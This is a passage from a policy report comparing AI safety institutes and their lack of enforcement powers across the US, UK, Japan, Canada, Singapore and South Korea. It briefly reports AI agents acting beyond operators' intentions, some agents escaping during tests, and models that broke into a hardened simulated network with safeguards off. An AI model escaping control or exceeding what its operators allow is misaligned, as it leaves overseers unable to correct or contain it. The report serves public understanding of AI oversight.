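Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before a House committee in July, in testimony reported by S&P Global (2026). He said BIS had needed no review by other departments. When a member asked whether BIS had analysed the models itself, he replied that risk assessment was the job of the institute at NIST.

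Kessler's answer suggests that the institute's work can support a compulsory order even though the institute can't issue one. Developers therefore have reason to be cautious, because what they voluntarily show the institute could later count against them. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, but this did not prevent the letter.

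Refusing to cooperate may be riskier still. Ami Bera, a Democratic member of the committee, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler, the official who administers the export controls, answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of a model if they didn't follow the path in the June order. Ropes & Gray had predicted that companies might come to feel obliged to join the framework, and Kessler's answer made this more likely.

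But export controls are a poor substitute for the Commission's powers. They let officials decide who may receive a model, but they don't require a developer to hand over test records, admit evaluators or add a safeguard. Lutnick got promises from Anthropic only by making them a condition of access to the company's own product. BIS would also struggle to justify restricting a model that a company offered only to Americans.

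The export-control letter took effect faster than most EU orders would, because Anthropic had no hearing first. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute. In Congress, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, also complained that officials were making policy through private letters to single companies, and the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter asking what the action meant for other developers.

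### The laws of California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures have imposed more regular duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, as well as information about each new model when they release it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

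New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, and the state has already opened registration, according to the trade publication The Paypers. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will begin in 2028.

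These laws compel the disclosure of some information and allow penalties. California's law gives officials no right to test a model or order it off the market. None of the three laws gives the federal institute any power of its own.

| Source of authority | Who holds it | What it can require of a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | CAISSI | Nothing beyond what the developer has agreed to |
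| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other federal agencies | Nothing, unless the developer takes part |
| Export controls | Commerce Department, through BIS | A licence before foreigners can receive a controlled item; whether this covers online access to a model is disputed |
| SB 53 | California | A published framework, information about new models, incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York | A published framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
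| SB 315, from January 2027 | Illinois | Duties similar to New York's, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI rules, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to win in court or persuade Congress to override the states.

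### Who controls the institute

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News in November 2026, reported that the institute had no permanent leader. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was also running the institute. The institute's budget was still $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

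The Associated Press also reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. The claim about publishing was too sweeping. The institute's assessment of GLM-5.3, a model released on 14 August, is on its website, and it helped write the October guidance on incidents. Just over two weeks after the article, it released another draft for comment, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help that a model gives someone with a task such as making a weapon. The more serious gap is in published results for leading American models, the ones its agreements let it test early.

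Two former officials told the Associated Press about the request for staff to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an earlier account that the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House. They would work under two officials there, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited to help manage the institute about six months earlier. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

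Some critics fear that political appointees could soften or withhold findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money. Both outcomes are possible, and outsiders would struggle to tell which had occurred while so many results stay private.

The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the institute. It replied that Trump had established his Super Intelligence Force, had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

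The institute has little power and weak independence because no statute sets out its structure. The Commerce Secretary can rename it, replace its director or share control of it without asking Congress. The AI Office also answers to politicians, but the Commission can't drop the duties that the AI Act gives it.

### Bills in Congress

Two bills in Congress would have made the institute more secure by writing it into law, while keeping its work with companies voluntary. In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, and a House committee approved a similar bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

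In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would go much further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to take part in a testing programme before releasing an advanced model, and would fine those that didn't at least $1 million a day. It would give the programme to the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories, so the Commerce Department's institute would still have no powers.

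The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that was new in August 2026, would put oversight of the most advanced models under a civilian-led federal framework. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argued that this work belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" rather than in the national security services.

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

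## The UK institute: a large testing body without a statute

The British institute has the same legal weakness as the American one. No act of Parliament created it, so ministers can rename, move or close it without Parliament's approval. But they have given it much more money than the American institute has, and it publishes detailed results about leading American models. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had built. It could warn people but had no power to make OpenAI act.

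### Quick to build, with no powers

British ministers can set up a unit inside a government department at any time, as long as Parliament has approved the department's spending. But they need an act of Parliament to create a regulator that can demand information from companies or fine them, and such an act often takes more than a year to prepare and pass.

Rishi Sunak's government chose the quicker route. The institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads.

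When the government turned its taskforce into the institute that November, the institute took over the safety research and evaluations. The department kept the taskforce's other jobs of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities, as Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023). The institute could therefore concentrate on risks, whereas the EU's AI Office has to promote AI as well as regulate it.

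The taskforce recruited quickly, partly because it had new money and did not have to wait for a law. Ministers could also approve salaries well above normal civil-service pay, though developers still offered more. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister. When he started in June 2023, the department employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI. By May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical staff.

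The government set up the institute quickly, without a statute, so it had no legal powers. In the founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that the institute was "not a regulator" and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". It would not certify any system as safe, and it would exchange information with companies "on a voluntary basis".

A developer can therefore withhold a model, or release it the day after the institute finds a serious danger, without facing a penalty.

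In the same document, ministers justified starting this way by arguing that governments couldn't regulate AI well until they understood it better, and that outsiders couldn't verify the tests developers ran on their own models. The institute would supply evidence to inform later regulation. This was a sensible first step in 2023, but it left the institute dependent on developers for the models it was supposed to check independently.

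### From safety to security

Technology secretary Peter Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. He said it would focus on security risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and would not work on freedom of speech or decide what counts as bias.

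This changed the institute's remit. The 2023 founding document had named four areas for evaluation, including the effect of AI on society, which covered bias and discrimination. The other three, misuse, weak safeguards and loss of human control, fitted the new name fairly easily. In a 2025 letter about the institute, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious users.

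In 2025, the institute said it had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The Associated Press's November 2026 comparison with the US institute implies a budget of about $80 million, so its funding still seems to be about the same.

The government has since announced much larger sums. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions £500 million from the latest Budget, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. But the £500 million also pays for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so only part of it can go to testing models.

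Much of the institute's recent work concerns hacking. According to tests it published in May 2026, the most advanced models could be relied on to finish longer and longer hacking tasks, with the length doubling every five months from late 2024 onwards. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited the result in a September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). Most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. Narayan also listed the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had reported AI agents acting beyond their operators' intentions over the summer.

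### The Zero Energy test

To measure models' hacking ability, the institute builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one called The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. The institute needed a harder range, so it spent five months designing, building and securing one called Zero Energy.

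The institute had planted a weak path in earlier ranges for models to find. Zero Energy had no planted path, and its security followed many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies. The institute built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design.

The institute tested three OpenAI models and published the results on 1 December. The figures below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

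| Model | Runs in which it broke into the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Without human help, the models formed ideas about how the network might be vulnerable, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

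The conditions favoured the models in three ways. OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off, so the results do not describe the version the public can use, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company's security team might notice an intruder during a 15-hour attack.

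Even so, the test is strong evidence of a rapid advance. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, so the range was not easy. GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than 40 per cent of the time and money that GPT-6 Astra did. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached "Critical" cyber capability, a category in the company's safety framework.

### What the institute could do with the result

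The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched the model within days. The institute could tell OpenAI what it had found, but it had no power to make OpenAI delay the launch, add a safeguard or hand over its own test records. The public learned of the result about two weeks after the launch.

The result had more influence on those who might have to defend themselves. The NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The advice is useful, but it leaves hospitals, councils and companies to deal with a danger that the developer is better placed to reduce.

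The institute also has the prime minister's attention. It wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to control them. It stressed that it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham responded the next day, which most regulators don't get from a head of government. He read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs, in an exchange that Byrne transcribed in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), and called for international limits on AI.

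The test of GPT-6.2 Astra showed what the model could do without safeguards. Even a regulator with the power to delay releases would have needed to know how well the safeguards worked before deciding whether the public version was too dangerous. But it could have legally demanded evidence of this and kept the model off the British market until the evidence arrived.

### No regulator for the model itself

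No other British regulator could have stepped in. In a 2023 white paper, the government decided against a single AI law and asked existing regulators to apply five general principles in their own sectors. These principles, which Parliament has never made binding, cover safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to challenge a decision.

Suppose a hospital, a bank and a search company all build products on the same model. The medicines regulator can examine the hospital's diagnostic tool, the Financial Conduct Authority can ask how the bank uses AI in lending, and Ofcom can apply online safety law to the search service. If the model is also very good at breaking into networks, none of these regulators has authority over the model itself.

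Narayan (2026) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from January, that data protection, competition, equality and online safety rules already apply to AI. Some of these rules apply directly to developers. For example, the data-protection regulator can investigate a developer for using personal data in training, but this does not let it regulate whether the finished model could help someone attack a power company.

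The Conservative government acknowledged this gap in February 2024, when it said that developers of highly capable general-purpose models might eventually need binding duties. It lost power five months later without proposing any.

### A law promised since 2024

Labour had a more definite plan. Its 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Ritchie recalls in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. After winning the election, Labour said in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, that it would seek to establish suitable legislation, but it did not list an AI bill.

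In November 2024, Kyle said a bill the following year would make developers' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and turn the institute into a separate public body with more independence from ministers. Both changes mattered, because the institute would still have depended on developers if it had no right to test their models, and ministers would still have controlled the testing if the institute had stayed inside a department.

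The bill did not appear. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it to stay in line with the new Trump administration, and because they feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Answering for the department in *AI Security Institute*, Clark (2025) said that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use by existing expert regulators. This differed from the manifesto, which had promised rules for the companies that develop the models.

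Ritchie wants the promise kept and argues that the case for it has become stronger. In 2024, that case rested mainly on what future models might be able to do. By 2026, Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown security flaws, and Anthropic, a private company, had decided who could use it.

The government announced a package of AI security measures in October 2026. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the package would include changes to legislation. Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain still had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It recommended new laws on specific risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention. The government normally replies to such reports within two months, so a formal response is due in January 2027.

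On 30 November, Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, called for countries to agree on four principles: people must be able to control AI, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. He told MPs that these experts could even work inside the companies. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on these principles when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

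These principles cover much of what the committee wanted, but Burnham did not announce a British law requiring developers to follow them. The government does plan to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require data centres, some IT companies, and essential services such as energy and water suppliers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That would help the government learn about attacks that use AI, but it would not give the institute a right to test the models used in them.

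### When developers set the terms

Critics have long argued that voluntary access leaves too much up to the developers. Leading companies agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release, but by spring 2024 Politico reported that the institute had been unable to get access to some of these models. According to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs was concerned about the reports and wanted the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if existing regulators lacked the powers they needed.

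The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London data and AI research organisation, has argued since 2024 that developers can decide which models the UK institute sees, when it sees them and how closely it can examine them. Ada Lovelace wants officials to have a legal right to that access and the power to stop an unsafe release. A speaker in a House of Lords debate in June 2026 cited its descriptions of the government's approach as "chronically insufficient" and "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

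Events in September supported the critics. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter in the House of Commons. Burnham acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, but he had no legal means of obtaining the model.

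Later that month, Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them. The institute therefore depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as that of the companies.

The government replies that the arrangement still works. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan said on 12 October that the institute would keep its early access. The Zero Energy test supports this, since four weeks later OpenAI provided an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra and turned off its safeguards for the testers. An unwilling company might have done only the minimum that a law required.

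But the test shows only that OpenAI cooperated on that occasion. The government's other argument, that regulators should deal with AI where it is used, doesn't answer the critics either. Some of the summer's agents escaped during tests, before hospital or bank regulators had any product to examine.

A stronger argument against a British law is that most leading developers are in the United States and China. The committee described them as beyond the UK's "jurisdictional reach". Parliament could still make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, as the EU has done with its own market, but a developer might then release its models there later or not at all. A legal right to test would have given OpenAI and Anthropic a legal duty to weigh against the White House's request, though it would not have removed the pressure from Washington in September.

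## Japan, Canada, Singapore and South Korea: four ways to keep the institute separate from enforcement

The British committee's point about jurisdictional reach applies equally to Japan, Canada, Singapore and South Korea, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. The four countries' AI laws nevertheless differ widely. South Korea has a binding act, Japan is drafting penalties, Canada's bill lapsed, and Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks. Each country has a safety institute, but none of the institutes enforces a law.

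### Japan: an institute inside a technology agency

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of Japan's institute, J-AISI, in December 2023, and it opened two months later. Its secretariat is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in the institute's work, along with five research and technology organisations, according to its own overview (J-AISI, 2026). Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also the group chief data officer of the insurer Sompo, a job that would be hard to combine with legal powers over companies.

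In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office acknowledged the weaknesses of the country's AI safety institute in a plan to strengthen it, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026). The institute had 31 staff, some of whom also had other jobs, and an initial ¥380 million from a supplementary budget. The Cabinet Office concluded that the institute lacked the people and equipment to build test tools or evaluate models itself. The institute had not checked any model for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions.

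The institute had mainly produced guides for companies on what to look for when evaluating an AI system, how to attack one to find its flaws, how to manage data quality and how to respond to incidents. Other organisations made some of its more technical products. The National Institute of Informatics prepared datasets for checking what models write in Japanese, and contractors including NEC built a tool that automatically tests whether a model gives harmful answers.

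Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers in December 2025 to aim for 200 staff, the size of the British institute. The Cabinet Office plans for only 60 staff in the first year and 100 by the 2028 financial year. The government also provided ¥8.8 billion in a supplementary budget, about 23 times the earlier sum, partly to prepare the institute to test advanced models before release.

Japan's governing party wants developers around the world to ask the institute for such tests. In October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic to share information about evaluations, develop benchmarks and discuss future technology. The Cabinet Office's summary does not mention access to unreleased models.

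### What Japan can do to a company that refuses

Japan's AI law, passed in May 2025 and fully in force since that September, is mainly meant to promote the technology. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* connects it to "agile governance", the Japanese government's view that rigid rules written in advance soon become obsolete in a field like AI.

For a developer, the relevant parts of Japan's AI law are Article 7, which requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures, and Article 16, which tells the government to gather information about AI and analyse cases in which its improper use has infringed people's rights. Officials can then offer companies "guidance, advice, information" and take other necessary measures. Neither article carries a penalty, as 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) explains.

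If a developer doesn't answer officials who ask how it tested a model's hacking ability, they can remind it of Article 7 and advise it to reply. They could perhaps publish the developer's name, since Article 16 lets them provide information, but they can't fine it or order it to hand over its testing records.

A government working group reported in November 2026 that some companies, which it did not name, had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16. One of its members pointed out that the article's provision on harmful cases assumes that someone's rights have already been infringed. It is therefore unclear whether officials could use the provision to ask about a dangerous model that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

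Under the Cabinet Office's plan, the institute will give technical support to these inquiries, for example on deepfakes or biased hiring software. This support may help officials ask better questions, but the institute can't make a company answer them.

### Japan's draft penalties

The working group, which includes legal scholars, lawyers, a computer scientist and business representatives, first met in late October. By 18 November it had an outline for changing the law, described in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). Providers of high-performance AI would have to take safety measures, report serious harm and answer government requests for information. The government could recommend improvements and then order them.

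The duties would cover models that could play a central part in cyber-attacks or in terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. They would apply to foreign companies whose services reach a certain level of use in Japan. The group had not decided how capable a model must be to be covered, or how large the penalties should be.

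The outline calls the penalties "indirect". A developer that neglected its safeguards would face a penalty only for defying the government afterwards. The outline is inconsistent about what counts as defiance. One passage mentions penalties for ignoring a recommendation, while another mentions them only for breaking a reporting duty or an order. The EU is stricter, because the Commission can fine a developer for breaching its safety duties without first issuing an order.

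Companies that spoke to the working group disagreed about how much to regulate. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary said voluntary efforts were not enough and supported clear rules for the most advanced developers, with government oversight. Google asked the government not to impose duties that apply before release and to limit incident reports to cases that caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, was concerned that the burden would fall mostly on the Japanese market if the rules did not apply to services from abroad.

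A government panel set out the bill on 27 November. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), relaying the news agency Jiji Press, reported that it includes incident reports, orders, punishment for companies that disobey, and a duty to guard against cyber-attacks. The government still has to finish the bill and submit it to parliament.

If the bill passes as outlined in November, Japanese officials will be able to compel information, order changes and penalise developers. The outline does not include a power to compel access to a model. It gives the new powers to the government and separately promises the institute a larger role, but does not define it.

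### Canada: an institute that outlived the bill

Canada planned its testing body and its enforcement office separately from the start. The government's C$2.4 billion AI package of April 2024 included C$50 million for a safety institute and C$5.1 million for the office of an AI and Data Commissioner, as Evertiq's *Canada commits CAD 2.4bn to grow its AI sector* reported. The commissioner was to help enforce the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, which had been before Parliament since June 2022.

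The act would have put duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. The government originally left that term to be defined in later regulations. In late 2023 it proposed amendments that would have extended the act to general-purpose systems. A minister could have demanded records, ordered an audit and told a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Courts could have fined a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue or C$10 million, whichever was higher, for breaking the main duties, and more for the most serious offences.

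The commissioner would have been a senior official in the minister's department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, using whatever powers the minister delegated. Critics objected that the same minister would both promote and police the AI industry. The department also houses the institute, so the regulator and the testing body would have had separate jobs within one department.

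Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025 and had Parliament prorogued the same day, so the bill lapsed. The institute survived because the government had launched it two months earlier by its own decision, with money already in the budget.

Canada's institute does relatively little research inside its department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. A small office there handles policy and international work, and two other organisations run the research, according to the department's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister.

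- The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, funds projects that outside scientists propose. It announced ten in June 2025, on subjects such as misinformation and making models follow human values. Two longer projects followed in November. One deals with AI-generated content in the justice system and the other with models that work poorly for speakers of minority dialects.
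- The National Research Council, a federal laboratory organisation, runs projects that the government chooses. It had started 13, including work on detecting deepfakes, the risks of autonomous agents and new benchmarks.

This is a much wider range of subjects than hacking and weapons, and much of the work is research for publication that isn't about any particular company's model. The institute does have a memorandum with Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of language models, to collaborate on safety research and testing. It and Australia lead the international network's research on AI-generated content. It contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to joint tests of how models behave in different languages.

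Canadian politics has moved away from a general AI law. The Logic reported that Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said in his first speech that the government would stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". iNFOnews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* reported a call for a narrower bill covering only threats to national security and society, such as systems that could help design weapons or copy themselves against instructions. The government had not indicated whether it would propose one.

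Canada's 2026 AI strategy offers a certification programme to help people identify trustworthy products, and new funding for work on standards. It also promises updated privacy legislation and online safety laws, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. Those laws could bind AI developers, but they deal with personal data and harmful content rather than a model's ability to help with cyber-attacks.

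### Singapore: a university centre and voluntary tests

In May 2024 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, designated the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the country's institute. The centre had been working on what Singapore calls "trust technologies", which include ways to share data without exposing it.

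The centre also received its funding before its new title. IMDA and the National Research Foundation gave it a S$50 million grant starting in October 2022, according to the Digital Trust Centre. It now studies how to test models, design and deploy them safely, and tell whether content is genuine. Its scientists give the government evidence for its policies, but they work at a university and have no authority over companies.

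Putting the institute in a university makes it easier to involve academics, and perhaps to reassure developers. It also separates the institute unusually clearly from enforcement. IMDA, by contrast, already regulates telecoms and media companies and can fine them. The government therefore had an experienced regulator close to the institute and could have asked Parliament to extend IMDA's powers to AI models, but it has preferred to offer companies tools and advice.

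The best-known tool is AI Verify, which Singapore launched in May 2022, about a week before it announced the Digital Trust Centre. The government saw it as a way to work on AI standards with partners abroad, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Singapore Grows Trust in the Digital Environment* (2022). A bank, for example, could use AI Verify to check a program that helps decide on loans. The bank would run technical tests, such as whether the program treats groups of customers differently, and answer questions about how its staff supervise it. AI Verify would then produce a report that the bank could show to customers or investors.

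AI Verify sets no pass mark, so the bank can keep using the program after a poor result, although the financial regulator might object under banking law. The government's Model AI Governance Framework, first published in 2019, is also voluntary. It recommends practices such as deciding when a person should review an AI's decision, and later versions cover generative AI and agents.

Singapore passes binding rules against particular harms. In 2024 it banned realistic deepfakes of candidates during elections. But it has no general AI law and does not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities.

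Singapore's institute has been active abroad, especially in testing models in languages that American and British testers tend to neglect. In late 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence brought together people from several Asian countries to look for cultural bias in language models. Singapore also helped lead the international network's multilingual tests. This work can reveal faults that an English-language test would miss, but developers decide whether to fix them.

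In May 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told an international conference on AI safety that the country wanted to be a trusted hub that combined innovation with strong governance, according to Indiplomacy. A small country that wants to attract AI companies has a reason to prefer voluntary tools. But a developer with a dangerous model can ignore them, and the developers that use AI Verify are probably the more careful ones.

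### South Korea: the ministry enforces, the institute advises

South Korea, like Japan, set up its institute before passing an AI law. The institute launched in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory. Parliament passed the AI Basic Act a month later, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026.

The act covers three groups of AI systems:

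- generative AI, whose providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label what it produces
- "high-impact" AI, which affects people's safety or rights in areas such as health care, energy and hiring
- "high-performance" AI, whose training used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and which meets further conditions set by the science ministry.

The third group most closely resembles the EU's category of models with systemic risk. Under Article 32, developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system that is both high-performance and high-impact must meet both sets of rules.

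The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the act. If it suspects that a developer skipped the risk assessment, it can demand documents and send officials to inspect the developer's premises and records. If they find a breach, the ministry can order the developer to correct it or stop the activity, and the developer faces a fine if it disobeys. Refusing an inspection or failing to appoint a required representative in South Korea can also lead to a fine, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

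A developer can't be fined just for breaching Article 32, so it pays nothing if it complies once the ministry issues an order. Japan's working group proposed much the same approach. The Korean act also lacks the EU's detailed rules on testing a developer's model, which cover access through an API and to source code. Korean officials could probably request a lot under their general inspection powers, but a developer could more easily dispute what it must provide.

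South Korea's maximum fine is ₩30 million, about $20,000 (Park 2026). The EU's maximum is at least €15 million, hundreds of times as much. A large developer could easily pay the Korean fine, so the order to stop is the more serious threat. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* also notes that the act, unlike the EU's, bans no uses of AI.

#### The institute's place in the act

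Of the six national institutes, only South Korea's has a basis in statute. Article 12 of the act allows the science minister to operate an institute and lists its tasks. They include analysing risks, researching evaluation methods and standards, cooperating with other countries, and supporting the safety measures that Article 32 requires. The list does not include investigating companies, issuing orders or imposing fines.

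A developer preparing a risk assessment could therefore use the institute's methods or ask for its help. If the developer refused to do one, the institute would have to leave the matter to the ministry.

The statute protects the institute better than its American and British counterparts are protected, but Article 12 provides only that the minister "may" operate it. The minister could therefore presumably shrink or close it without breaking the act.

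Testing and enforcement are also less separate in South Korea than they appear. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the same minister is responsible for AI policy, for enforcing the act and for running the institute. The minister could ask the institute's researchers to help inspectors understand a model, so a developer that had shown the researchers the model's weaknesses in confidence might worry that the information would reach inspectors. American developers have the same concern about evidence that the US institute gathers.

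#### A law in force without fines

The duties have applied since January 2026, but the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year on fines and said it would also put off most investigations. It makes exceptions only in rare cases of serious harm, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

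A developer that never submitted its Article 32 results would be breaking the law in December 2026, but the ministry would normally offer guidance instead of opening a case. If the developer's model had contributed to someone's death, the ministry could investigate at once. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, the ministry has also published guidelines on the duties and set up a help desk, run by the Korea Software Industry Association.

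IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government has neutralised its own law by delaying the consequences and narrowing which companies the law covers. It quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". A company that has never had to assess an AI system may still need the extra time. The grace period will end in January 2027 at the earliest, so nobody yet knows how strictly the ministry will enforce the act.

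The EU also delayed enforcement, but legislators wrote the start date into the AI Act, whereas in South Korea the ministry decides how long to wait.

### Whether a law exists and who enforces it

In the EU, one body tests advanced models and enforces the law on them. A testing body needs binding rules before it can enforce anything, but a country can pass such rules and give enforcement to a different body.

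| Jurisdiction | Binding AI law for developers | Who enforces it | Role of the testing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Commission, through the AI Office | Tests models and enforces the law |
| South Korea | Yes, with fines deferred until at least January 2027 | Science ministry | Research, evaluation methods and support for developers |
| Japan | A duty to cooperate, without penalties; a stricter bill is in preparation | No one can compel a company to comply | Guides, test tools and technical support for government inquiries |
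| Canada | None; the bill lapsed in January 2025 | No one | Research through CIFAR and the National Research Council |
| Singapore | None; binding rules only for particular harms | No one | Research, testing methods and advice to the government |

Japan's Cabinet Office grouped the world's approaches differently in its April 2026 plan. It put Britain and the United States together because their governments were building their own capacity to test models. It described the EU as relying on law and market rules. It grouped South Korea with Singapore and Canada as countries that rely on open-source tools and their research communities. That grouping makes sense for the Korean institute, but it leaves out the Korean ministry, which had been able to issue orders under the AI Basic Act since January.

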